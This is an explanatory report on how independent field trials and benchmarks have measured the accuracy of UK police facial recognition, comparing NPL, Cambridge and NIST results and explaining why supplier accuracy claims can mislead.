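# What independent field trials of police facial recognition show about evaluating deployed AI

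## How police facial recognition works and how it can be tested

Facial recognition software estimates how similar two face images are. Police use it to identify people by comparing a picture of an unknown person with stored pictures of known people. An officer then reviews the most similar pictures. Forces in Britain and the United States have used the software this way for more than two decades, in investigations and on the street.

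The accuracy of police facial recognition "cannot be explained by a single figure", according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's public guide to its own test results, although suppliers and forces often summarise it as one percentage. The software can miss a person the police are looking for or wrongly flag someone they are not. How often each error happens depends on the camera, the crowd, the settings and the officers as well as the software, so laboratory results may not hold on the street. Independent researchers have measured a handful of real deployments to find out.

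### The three police uses

In a **retrospective search**, an investigator starts with a stored image, such as a CCTV still or a photograph from social media, and software looks for similar faces in a police database. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 such searches in 2024. The Police National Database, which forces across the UK share, holds more than 16.5 million facial records. South Wales Police used an early retrospective system to search about 450,000 custody photographs, the pictures police take after an arrest. The software returned up to 200 faces in order of similarity, and an operator decided whether any was worth passing to the investigating officer as intelligence (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018, *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*). If the right face is not in the database, every result is false (*Impact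 of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, 2024).

**Live facial recognition** compares the faces of people passing a camera in real time with a watchlist, the set of images of people the police are looking for that day. Watchlists in South Wales usually held 600 to 800 people in 2017–18, and recent ones in Essex have held about 1,900 to 2,600. By March 2026, according to POST, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live recognition, and in 2024 the cameras scanned 4.6 million faces. Most of the cameras are mounted on vans. London's Metropolitan Police has also tried cameras on lampposts in Croydon, which officers monitor remotely. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported plans to bring them to the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

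**Operator-initiated** recognition runs on an officer's phone. The officer photographs the person in front of them and searches police images for a match, mainly when the person cannot or will not give a name. Police in South Wales and Gwent already use it. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police gave it to 100 officers for a trial lasting six months, according to Privacy International (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objected that the officers scan people without their consent.

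Live recognition has had the most outside scrutiny, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because very few of the people who pass the camera are on the watchlist.

### One face, from the camera to the identity check

Suppose a man walks down a shopping street towards a police van with cameras on it. He enters the zone of recognition, the stretch of pavement where the camera's view is good enough for the software to work. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, counts each walk through the zone facing the camera as one "recognition opportunity".

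The software first has to detect a face in the picture. In South Wales, a white box appeared on the operator's screen around each face the software found. Operators could set how many frames it analysed per second, how many faces it analysed per frame, and the minimum number of pixels between the eyes for it to process a face. Detection may fail if someone is looking at their phone or walking behind a taller person. That matters only if they are on the watchlist, in which case the police have missed them before any comparison takes place. Davies and colleagues watched the system freeze, lag and crash when crowds filled the frame, and found that the cameras worked poorly as daylight faded. Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald report in *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing*, their account of a 2023 workshop, that the software recognised shorter people less often, particularly on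 a packed Oxford Street.

Once it has found the face, the software converts its features into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares this with the template of every image on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. Suppliers use their own scales. NEC, which supplies the Metropolitan Police and South Wales, scores from 0 to 1, while forces using Corsight software work with numbers such as 55. Scores can be wrong in two ways. A stranger can score high because they resemble somebody on the list, and some faces do so repeatedly; engineers call people with such faces "lambs". Someone who is on the list can also score low because their watchlist photograph is old or blurred. Poor photographs can cause false matches as well. Essex Police traced the first four false alerts it recorded to low-quality images in the system.

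The software raises an alert if a face's best score is at or above the threshold, and otherwise discards the face at once. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alerts but more missed matches. Because the software cannot tell a stranger from a wanted person it has failed to recognise, it discards both, so missed matches do not appear in the log of alerts.

After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures and judges whether the alert is credible enough to act on, a step called adjudication. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes how officers in a London control room studied the images and radioed a description to a team on the street, which tried to find the person, stop them and check their identity. An adjudicator can dismiss a correct alert or believe a false one. The street team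 can stop the wrong person or fail to find anyone, and on four occasions the person had disappeared into the crowd. Placing the team close to the cameras made people easier to find but left officers in the control room less time to judge the alert.

An alert becomes a verified match, shown to be right or wrong, when officers check the person's identity. If the adjudicator rejects an alert, no identity check follows, so its status depends on one officer's visual judgement. Reports differ on whether a true positive requires an identity check. Davies and colleagues count a match as a true positive if the operators judged it correct, whether or not anyone then checked the person's identity.

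A correct match can still lead to a bad stop if the watchlist is out of date. In London, the software flagged some people for serious offences that the criminal justice system had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them over lesser matters. Measures of matching accuracy don't capture this problem because the matches themselves are correct.

### Counting the outcomes

There are four possible outcomes for each passer-by up to the point of an alert. The counts below are invented for a day when 10,000 people pass the camera, including 20 who are on the watchlist.

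| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 16 (correct alerts) | 4 (missed matches) | 20 |
| Not on the watchlist | 10 (false alerts) | 9,970 (correctly ignored) | 9,980 |
| Total | 26 | 9,974 | 10,000 |

Four fractions describe this table:

- True positive identification rate (TPIR): of the people on the watchlist who pass the camera, the share the system correctly flags. Here 16/20, or 80%.
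- False positive identification rate (FPIR): of the people not on the watchlist who pass, the share it wrongly flags. Here 10/9,980, or about 0.1%.
- Precision: of all alerts, the share that are correct. Here 16/26, or about 62%.
- Base rate: the share of passers-by who are in fact on the watchlist. Here 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

All four are true of the same street on the same day. A press officer could accurately say that the system wrongly flags one stranger in a thousand, and a critic could just as accurately say that more than a third of its alerts are wrong.

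Police can estimate only some of these measures from an ordinary deployment. They know how many alerts they had and how many of those that led to a stop were correct, so they can estimate precision. They can also estimate FPIR, using the total number of faces as the denominator, because almost nobody who passes is on the watchlist. They cannot estimate TPIR or the base rate, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked by unnoticed.

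FPIR also depends on the length of the watchlist. If a stranger has a small probability *f* of matching any one image, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match across *N* images is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. This is close to *N* × *f* as long as the result stays small, so a list ten times as long produces roughly ten times as many false alerts. In the invented example, the number would rise from 10 to about 100. TPIR would hardly change, because the man's own photograph is still on the list. The National Physical Laboratory relies on this rule. It ran its 2026 test against about 180,000 images, far more than any police watchlist so far, to produce enough errors to count. It then divided the false positive rate by 10 and by 100 to estimate the rates for shorter lists. An FPIR is close to meaningless without a watchlist size and a threshold. The laboratory includes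 both in its notation, writing the two measures as TPIR(*N*, *R*, *T*) and FPIR(*N*, *T*), where *T* is the threshold and *R* is the number of candidates returned, which is one in live use.

### Benchmarks, standardised tests and field trials

A benchmark tests the algorithm alone on a fixed set of images. The best known come from NIST, the US standards institute, whose report on searches of this kind covers more algorithms and larger image sets than any other experiment. Benchmarks are good for ranking algorithms because every supplier's software is tested on the same images, and anyone with those images can repeat the test. They don't test the police force's cameras or watchlist, conditions on the street, or how officers use the system.

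A standardised test is closer to police work but still uses a fixed set of material. For the National Physical Laboratory's tests of live recognition, 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets joined the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Each was to walk through the zone ten times and have a barcode scanned at every pass, so the evaluators knew that the software had nearly 4,000 chances to recognise a volunteer. In 2026 the laboratory ran Corsight's software on the recordings twice. The watchlist for the first run included the volunteers' photographs, so every failure to flag a volunteer was a missed match. The laboratory left those photographs out for the second run, so that any alert on a volunteer was false.

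Testing different suppliers' software on the same recordings makes the results comparable, but it also limits the test to the conditions in which the recordings were made. Some of those conditions made recognition easier. The days were bright and sunny, and the evaluators told the volunteers not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. They also photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on the day of the recording, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The test did not cover adjudication.

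A field trial measures a real deployment, with the force's own cameras, settings and officers. It captures what the other methods leave out, but it controls very little. South Wales Police switched to a newer NEC algorithm in October 2017, partway through the Cardiff evaluation, while its operators were still learning the system. Results improved, and Davies and colleagues credit both the new algorithm and the operators' growing experience, but their data cannot cleanly separate the two effects. Like police records, an ordinary field trial also cannot count missed matches. A seeded trial solves this by putting volunteers on the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras during the deployment. In Chelmsford, University of Cambridge researchers used 188 actors for this, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

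ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, uses similar but slightly different categories. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored data, a scenario evaluation tests a complete system on live subjects in a simulated setting, and an operational evaluation studies a system in actual use. The National Physical Laboratory classes its 2026 test as a technology evaluation, the same category as a NIST benchmark, even though the video came from Oxford Street.

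### The main independent evaluations

Seven evaluations supply most of the evidence on British police use. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC's software in all three uses. Its two tests from 2025 covered retrospective search. One examined Idemia software intended for a new national matching service (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025), and the other examined a Cognitec algorithm (Home Office, *Summary*). Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes the three Cambridge studies.

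"Independent" covers several arrangements. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public research funder, paid for Fussey and Murray's work, while most of the other evaluators worked for bodies that were using the technology or planning to. This may have influenced which questions those evaluators studied, but it is no reason to distrust their counts.

The University of Essex and Essex Police are separate bodies with easily confused names. The university studied the Metropolitan Police in London, while researchers from Cambridge ran trials with Essex Police, the force for the county of Essex.

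| Evaluator | Force and place | Dates | Funder or commissioner | Supplier | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff University (Davies and colleagues) | South Wales Police, at events including the 2017 Champions League final | May 2017 to March 2018; published 2018 | Home Office grant to the force, which required an independent evaluation | NEC | Live alerts, operators' decisions and arrests; retrospective searches; a small seeded trial |
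| University of Essex (Fussey and Murray) | Metropolitan Police, in Stratford, Soho and Romford | June 2018 to February 2019; published 2019 | ESRC; the force paid for the deployments | NEC | Live alerts, adjudication, street stops, watchlists and human rights compliance |
| National Physical Laboratory | Metropolitan Police; live recordings from London and Cardiff | Recorded 2022; published 2023 | Home Office science funding awarded to the force | NEC | TPIR and FPIR, overall and by demographic group, in all three uses |
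| National Physical Laboratory | No single force; planned national matching service | Published 2025 | Home Office, with the police chiefs' council and chief scientific adviser's office | Idemia | Accuracy of retrospective search, overall and by demographic group |
| National Physical Laboratory | No single force; retrospective search | Published 2025 | Home Office | Cognitec | Accuracy of retrospective search, overall and by demographic group |
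| National Physical Laboratory | No new deployment; the 2022 recordings | Published March 2026 | National Biometric Function, with the policing chief scientific adviser's office; Essex Police also describes itself as a commissioner | Corsight | TPIR and FPIR in live use, by threshold, demographic group and location |
| University of Cambridge | Essex Police, with a seeded trial in Chelmsford | January to June 2025; published March 2026 | Essex Police, with the Home Office and police chiefs' council | Corsight, with Digital Barriers | Live accuracy by threshold and demographic group; who was on the watchlists; effect on crime |

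## Checking what a claimed accuracy figure measured

Britain has no nationally agreed accuracy standard for live facial recognition, so a force that wants to buy a system has to ask the supplier for test results and judge them itself. Essex Police did so in 2024, according to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's review of whether its system treats people fairly. The supplier offered results from two American tests run in 2022. The force also cited a British test of a different company's software.

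### What suppliers claim

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose software the Home Office plans to use for national searches, announced in August that it was "#1 in all Mugshot Identification types" in NIST's latest benchmark. It also said that the benchmark "evaluates performance in real-world scenarios" and that IDEMIA's errors on visa photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement contains no error rate. First place shows that IDEMIA's rivals did worse, and a 40% fall could be from 5% to 3% or from 0.5% to 0.3%.

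ROC (2025), an American supplier, used its NIST results to describe its product as "one of the world's most consistently accurate face recognition algorithms". Those results came from photographs taken at kiosks and in immigration lanes, which the software searched against 1.6 million identities. They are more relevant to an airport than to a police van on a high street.

### How NIST ranks algorithms

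NIST calls its programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Reports from before a recent rebranding use the older name, Face Recognition Vendor Test. The part that matters most for police is "1:N identification", in which the software searches for one face among many. It works roughly like this:

1. A supplier submits a prototype of its algorithm, which NIST tests as a black box. Developers never see most of the test images, so they cannot train on them, as NIST explains.
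2. NIST loads a gallery, its term for the database of known faces. The mugshot galleries described in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) hold 1.6 million or 12 million people.
3. It searches the gallery with further photographs, some of people who are in it and some of people who are not.
4. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that a fixed share of the searches for people outside the gallery wrongly produce a match. The usual share is 0.3%, which is an FPIR of 0.003.
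5. At that threshold it counts how often the algorithm misses people who are in the gallery. This is the false negative identification rate, or FNIR, which equals 1 − TPIR. The algorithm with the fewest misses ranks first.

Fixing the false positive rate makes the ranking fair, because otherwise a supplier could reduce its misses by lowering the threshold. But NIST uses the test images to find the threshold that produces that rate for each algorithm, whereas a police force has to choose a threshold in advance, for images it has not yet collected.

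NIST also runs an "investigation" mode with no threshold, in which the algorithm returns its best candidates however low they score. This resembles a retrospective search, so a buyer can learn little about live alerts from an investigation score.

*Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, a 2026 article by the psychologists Ritchie and Gray, reports that the top 16 algorithms all missed fewer than 1% of people with false positives held at 0.3%. NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% in NIST's July 2024 results (ID Tech Wire, 2024, *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*). By August 2026 IDEMIA led the mugshot tests, and the gaps between suppliers were narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the rankings (Singal, 2026,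 *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). Different suppliers have also led different image categories, so a claim that a supplier ranks first should include the category and date.

### From mugshots to the street

People in NIST's mugshots stand about two metres from the camera, and the photographer usually tells them to look at it. People on a street are walking, often behind somebody else, and the lighting is uncontrolled. The software also has to process the video in real time, and in a crowd it may have to skip frames or faces. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) mainly used 26.6 million well-controlled portraits, though it also included a small set of faces from surveillance-style video. By 2020 the regular reports covered mugshots, profile views and webcam photographs, but no street video.

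NIST's test is harder than police work in one respect, because its gallery of 12 million is 1,200 times as long as a watchlist of 10,000. If false positives grow in proportion to the length of the list, a false positive rate of 0.3% on the gallery corresponds to about 1 in 400,000 on the watchlist. This estimate applies only to photographs as good as NIST's, and some algorithms' false positives do not grow in proportion to the length of the list.

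Ritchie and Gray argue that police facial recognition is now very accurate, relying on the NIST scores and a National Physical Laboratory figure of 99% for database searches. Their evidence supports this claim fairly well for retrospective searches with good photographs, but it includes no measurement of live recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings with cooperative people, but describes accuracy on surveillance images of uncooperative people as "much lower and more difficult to measure".

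The usual reply is that a benchmark is a screening test. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) sets out this position for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The two forces knew from NIST's results that their algorithm was strong, and they then hired the National Physical Laboratory to find out how it performed in operational use. NIST also screens developers before they can enter its one-to-many evaluation. They must first do well at one-to-one verification, an easier task in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST set a new minimum score for this task in October 2026.

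I think the reply makes a correct but limited point. Software that performs poorly on posed mugshots is unlikely to do better on Oxford Street.

 A good score is much weaker evidence that software will do well there, as the laboratory's test of NEC's system showed.

### The 2023 test of NEC's software

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the National Physical Laboratory's test of NeoFace V4, the NEC software that both forces were using. The test had 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, compared with 401 in the laboratory's 2026 test on the same recordings. Staff took custody-style photographs, phone pictures and ordinary snapshots of the volunteers, who added selfies. The volunteers walked through the crowds at five deployments, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. The laboratory estimated that about 132,000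 members of the public walked towards the cameras over the five days.

The volunteers were not on the watchlists the police were running on those days, because alerts on volunteers would have interrupted the operation. The laboratory instead saved the video and replayed it through NeoFace that autumn, using a watchlist of about 178,000 custody images of 116,000 people. The Metropolitan Police supplied the images, which were balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. The laboratory left out about 2,000 images that the software rejected at its default settings. Many of these were presumably poor, so leaving them out probably improved the results.

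The laboratory replayed the video at thresholds from 0.56 to 0.64. At NEC's default of 0.60, and with the face-detection settings it chose for its headline result, it found:

| Measure | Watchlist | Result | How the laboratory got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPIR | 178,000 images plus the volunteers | 89% | Observed in about 4,000 walks |
| FPIR | 178,000 images | 0.30% | Observed: 12 false alerts in about 4,000 walks |
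| FPIR | 10,000 images | 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000 | Scaled down from the row above |
| FPIR | 1,000 images | 0.002%, or 1 in 60,000 | Scaled down in the same way |

The often-quoted "1 in 6,000" is an estimate. The laboratory divided 0.30% by 17.8, the ratio between the two watchlist lengths. It could not use alerts on the 132,000 passers-by, because nobody knew who they were and some might have been among the custody images. The estimate rests on 12 false alerts involving seven volunteers. Even if those alerts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 11,500. Some volunteers set off more than one alert, so the real uncertainty is wider.

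The 89% also depends on the face-detection settings. With stricter settings on the London footage, TPIR was 85%. The laboratory then let the software accept less clear and less frontal faces, which raised TPIR to 89% and false alerts from 10 to 12.

The same study tested Neoface on both still photographs and street video of the same volunteers. When the laboratory searched with about 4,000 still photographs, Neoface ranked the right person first every time. Those searches had no threshold, which makes the task easier, but only 13 of the correct matches scored below 0.653, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caused at most 13 misses, or about 0.3%. At that threshold on the video, Neoface missed 11% of the same people. Most of the difference must come from the move to street video, with its crowds, angles and light. Crowding alone lowered TPIR from 91%, when up to 70 people a minute were walking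 towards the camera, to 85% when there were more.

The laboratory describes its data as collected "in the operational environment under operational settings". The streets, crowds and police cameras were operational, but the matching took place months later, on compressed video with an artificial watchlist, and no officer judged the alerts. Replaying the video also let the laboratory fix a problem that a live deployment could not have corrected afterwards. In Cardiff, heat of up to 33°C made the cameras malfunction, staff installed a replacement without the usual set-up, and recognition fell sharply. The laboratory reran that footage with settings that accepted smaller faces and faces turned further from the camera, and Cardiff's TPIR rose to 94%, the best of the five days.

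### The threshold Essex Police borrowed

Mansfield recommended running NeoFace at a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible, to keep false alerts rare and avoid differences between ethnic groups. Essex Police adopted this figure in an earlier version of its equality assessment, which said the force would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" because false positives were equitable at that level. But Essex used Corsight's software rather than NeoFace, as Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* pointed out in May 2025, using documents that Big Brother Watch had obtained.

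Suppliers score similarity on their own scales, so 0.6 from NeoFace and 60 from Corsight may not mean the same degree of similarity. Jennings gives the threshold as 55 at every deployment, so the force does not appear to have followed its own document either. His 2026 version corrects the mistake and describes any threshold as "bespoke to the specific software".

The main figure Corsight supplied at procurement was a "bias differential" of 0.0006 from NIST's 2022 testing, the gap between the highest and lowest false match rates among four demographic groups. NIST confirmed to Computer Weekly that the figure related to one-to-one verification. The threshold in that test gave a false match in about 1 in 1,000 comparisons, but Essex compares each passer-by with about 2,000 images. If the comparisons were independent, the same threshold would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%, of people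 who aren't on the watchlist. No force could work with that many false alerts, so the bias figure comes from a threshold far from any that police would use.

Computer Weekly also found nothing in NIST's public data to support the claim that Corsight's differential was the lowest of any algorithm. Corsight called the article "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not say which facts were wrong. It said tests had proved its software the least biased in the industry.

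The second piece of evidence came from a US Department of Homeland Security test in September 2022, in which Corsight's algorithm correctly identified 99.8% of people. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch objected that the study had looked for bias only in correct identifications, not in false ones, which lead to wrongful stops.

Before going live, Essex ran its own two-day test in July 2024, with police officers as subjects, and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 0.45. This is reassuring about major faults, but the force would have needed about 18,000 passes without a false alert to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 6,000. A two-day acceptance test probably had far fewer. In reply to a freedom of information request in January 2025, the force acknowledged that it had neither carried out nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. The Cambridge and National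 Physical Laboratory studies came later. Kent Police (2026) also list the supplier-provided 2022 results as evidence in their own assessment.

### A checklist for reading an accuracy figure

- **Is it the same product and version?** An older version of NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police tried between 2016 and 2019, had a TPIR of about 72% and an FPIR of about 1 in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000. Those figures were out of date by 2022. As of May 2025, Corsight had not submitted an algorithm to NIST since mid-2022.
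- **What was the threshold?** A buyer needs both error rates at the threshold the force will use. On the 2022 footage, NeoFace's TPIR was 94% at 0.56 and 79% at 0.64, so a supplier could truthfully quote either.
- **How long was the watchlist?** It is also worth asking whether the tester observed the false positive rate at that length or scaled it from another list.
- **Whose cameras were they, and where?** The answer should cover crowding, light and camera position, and whether anyone adjusted the settings after seeing the results.
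- **Who walked past, and how good were their watchlist photographs?** Corsight's software recognised 89% of the laboratory's volunteers at a threshold of 55, but only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist in Cambridge's Chelmsford trial at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update.
- **Who ran the test, and who summarised it?** The National Physical Laboratory used Metropolitan Police equipment and a batch-search program that NEC wrote to its specification, and its report discloses both. A supplier's summary of somebody else's test needs more caution. After the Homeland Security test, Corsight advertised itself as "#1 in overall recognition". The department responded that it did not know what the claim referred to, and that its rules required companies to clear such claims with it first.

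## Setting up a trial that can detect missed matches

Police on London's railways spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, as Liang reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations, or perhaps some did and the software missed them. We can't tell which from these totals, because the software discards the scans of wanted people it misses along with everyone else's.

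Busier deployments also leave the number of missed matches unknown. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that after the force resumed live recognition, it scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and received 173 alerts, none of them false. If the software recognises 89% of the wanted people who pass, about 194 walked by and it missed 21. If it recognises 50.7%, about 341 walked by and it missed 168. Both percentages come from independent tests of Corsight's software at the threshold Essex uses, published in the same month.

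Police can find some missed matches by replaying recorded footage at a lower threshold. After a false alert in Southend on 19 October 2024, Essex Police replayed the day's footage with the threshold at 40 instead of 55. Jennings reports that the replay produced nine alerts, the five from the live deployment and four more on people who appeared to be on the watchlist. One of the five live alerts was the false one, so if all four extra alerts were right, the live system had caught four of at least eight wanted people. Eight is far too few for a reliable rate (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%), and officers judged the extra matches by eye. A replay also misses anyone who scores below 40 or whose face the software never detects, so it gives only a minimum number of misses.

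### Designing a seeded trial

Evaluators can count every miss in a seeded trial because they know which volunteers walked past and when, but the result depends heavily on how they set up the trial.

Evaluators first have to decide how many people to recruit and how many times each should walk past the cameras. In its 2026 test of Corsight's software, the National Physical Laboratory calculated a true positive identification rate for each of its 401 volunteers. These rates averaged 89.3%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87.5% to 91%. If the 3,988 walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. It was larger because the software missed some volunteers repeatedly and others hardly ever. The walks gave about as precise an estimate as 1,200 walks by different people would have. With a fixed number of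 walks, an evaluator therefore gets a more precise estimate by recruiting more volunteers than by having the same ones walk again.

Chance affects the results of small trials much more. In the Cardiff evaluation of 2017–18, Davies and colleagues ran a small field trial that they called rudimentary. The software recognised volunteers about 76% of the time. If it had recognised them in 19 of 25 independent passes, which is also 76%, the 95% confidence interval would run from 55% to 91%.

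Police staff are the easiest volunteers to find. During its trials between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police put staff on a "blue list" and had them walk past the cameras among the public. Staff are imperfect stand-ins for wanted people because they know where the cameras are, and because a colleague in the control room may recognise them without help from the software.

Germany's Federal Police instead recruited about 300 regular users of Berlin's Südkreuz station for a trial that began in August 2017 and ran for a year. The participants carried transponders that recorded when they passed the test cameras. Commuters hurry, look at their phones and change their coats with the seasons, so they probably behave more like the public than volunteers briefed to walk past a camera do. The interior ministry announced a hit rate above 80%. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association,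 objected that the figure came from combining three suppliers' systems.

Evaluators then choose whose photographs go on the watchlist. They use volunteers on the list to measure misses and the others to measure false alerts. With recorded video, they can test everyone both ways, as in the laboratory's two runs. In a live trial, each volunteer is either on the list or off it when they pass the camera, so evaluators have to split the group, preferably at random, or swap the lists partway through the day.

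The quality of the watchlist photographs also affects what a trial measures. The laboratory photographed its volunteers indoors under diffuse light, against a plain grey background, with the head square to the camera, and staff retook any picture that did not meet the police standard. A force's own watchlist is more mixed. Essex Police takes images from its existing records and, for missing people, from family and friends, and Jennings acknowledges that some may be several years old. A trial that uses only high-quality photographs measures what the software can do with a good watchlist. To find out how many wanted people a force is missing, the evaluators would need photographs that vary as much in quality as the force's own.

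The walking route determines what counts as a pass. In 2022 the evaluators marked start and end points so that each round trip took at least a minute, and they used the log of barcode scans as the denominator for TPIR. Dividing by the number of faces the software detected would have left out every walk on which it found no face, making TPIR too high. Two cameras covered the zone, so the software could record one walk twice, or more often if somebody stepped in front of the volunteer. The laboratory combined these records into a single recognition opportunity, so the software needed only one good view per walk.

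Volunteers need a real crowd around them, but they can easily distort it. The evaluators told them not to bunch into one large group and suggested walking in pairs, with conversation allowed. Hats and sunglasses were up to them. Even with the same briefing and the same software, Corsight's results varied from day to day:

| Day in 2022 | Place | Volunteers | Passers-by per minute (estimate) | TPIR at threshold 55 |
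|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Oxford Street | 71 | 57 | 84.2% |
| 14 July | Oxford Street | 60 | 73 | 91.0% |
| 16 July | Oxford Street | 89 | 79 | 85.4% |
| 28 July | Piccadilly Circus | 136 | 67 | 93.3% |
| 13 August | Cardiff, Queen Street | 45 | 26 | 91.2% |

Crowd size alone does not explain the pattern, since the quietest of the three Oxford Street days had the lowest TPIR. Different volunteers came on different days, which also affected the results. A force that tested only on 7 July would have reported a TPIR of 84%, compared with 93% if it had tested only on 28 July. A trial should therefore cover several days and more than one site.

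Finally, the officers should not know which alerts concern volunteers. Knowing will not change the software's score, but it may change how the officers behave. An officer who expects a test may study each alert more carefully than usual, or accept an alert without checking it because the person is obviously a volunteer. The 2022 volunteers wore distinctive lanyards that were often visible in the pictures. The lanyards helped the laboratory sort its results afterwards, but in a live test of adjudication they would have shown officers who the volunteers were.

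### Two results for Corsight's software

The Cambridge researchers Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey published their report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, in March 2026. Their seeded trial took place in February 2025. Liberty Investigates says 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during a live deployment. According to Jennings, the researchers wanted to know how often the software recognised people they knew were present, how often it flagged people it should not have, and whether either rate varied with age, sex or ethnicity. They also looked at occlusions, meaning anything that hides part of a face. Jennings calls the trial a "broad replication" of the laboratory's earlier test of NEC's software.

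Biometric Update reported that the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. The laboratory's figure for Corsight's Apollo 4 at the same threshold was 89.3%. At the first rate, the system would miss about 10 of every 20 wanted people who passed, and at the second, about two.

False alerts were rare in each test. The laboratory recorded seven, involving three volunteers, with a watchlist of about 180,000 images. That is equivalent to a rate of about 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800 images. The Cambridge researchers counted six people whom the software misidentified.

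The two designs differed in almost everything except the supplier and the threshold:

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Place and season | London and Cardiff, on bright days in July and August 2022 | Chelmsford, in February 2025 |
| Matching | Run later, on stored video | Run live, during a deployment |
| Cameras | Those of the 2022 London and Cardiff deployments | On Essex Police's vans |
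| Volunteers | 401 extras, actors and police cadets | 188 paid actors |
| Watchlist | About 180,000 custody images, plus the volunteers | Essex lists average about 2,000 |
| Faces | Volunteers told not to look down at phones | Occlusions studied as a possible cause of differences |
| Result given as | Average of each volunteer's share of successful walks | Share of people on the watchlist |

Jennings's summary of the Cambridge trial leaves out the number of walks per actor, the source of their watchlist photographs, the software version and whether the officers knew who the actors were. Each of these could affect the 50.7% figure or how to interpret it.

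### What could explain the gap

Chance can't account for a gap of almost 39 percentage points. Even if only 50 of the actors had been on the watchlist and each had walked past once, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around 50.7% would be only about 65%.

The length of the watchlist doesn't explain it either. A longer list gives a stranger's photograph more chances to outscore the right one, so the laboratory's much longer list should, if anything, have lowered its TPIR. The mix of volunteers can't fully explain it. The group that Corsight recognised least often in the laboratory's test still had a TPIR of 86%, so no mix of those groups could have produced 51% under the same conditions. A modest shift in the scoring scale between software versions wouldn't be enough on its own, because TPIR on the 2022 recordings was still 83% at a threshold of 63.

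Several other differences could have mattered a great deal:

- **Cameras and light.** The height of a camera, its lens and its distance from the pavement affect how large and how frontal each face appears. The laboratory's five days produced a range of only nine points, but all five were sunny summer days. Chelmsford in February may have been well outside that range.
- **Watchlist photographs.** Essex Police's system had a record of accepting poor ones. Jennings traced the false alert of October 2024 to a low-resolution thumbnail, after which Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such images. In August 2025 it still accepted a file of 1.9 kilobytes. The Chelmsford trial fell between the two incidents, so the system may not have screened out poor photographs of the actors, if there were any.
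- **Behaviour and clothing.** The laboratory chose to measure accuracy on faces the system could process, and its briefing reduced the number of faces that volunteers hid by accident. Hats, scarves and lowered heads would have made the Chelmsford test harder.
- **Live processing.** Software in a van has to keep up with the crowd, while software running on stored video can take longer over each frame.
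- **The definition of a pass.** A walk past a van is not necessarily a walk through the zone of recognition. If the Cambridge count included actors whose faces the camera never saw properly, 50.7% describes the whole deployment, including where the van stood. The percentage is not a whole number of people out of 188, so the denominator must have been either some of the actors or a count of passes.
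- **Software version.** The laboratory tested Apollo 4. Corsight changed its algorithm in response to the Cambridge results, so the version that Essex Police ran in February 2025 may not have been the one in the laboratory's test.

Several moderate problems can combine to produce a low TPIR. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cameras got a usable view on 75% of passes and that poor photographs limited the software to recognising the person in 68% of those. The overall TPIR would be 51%.

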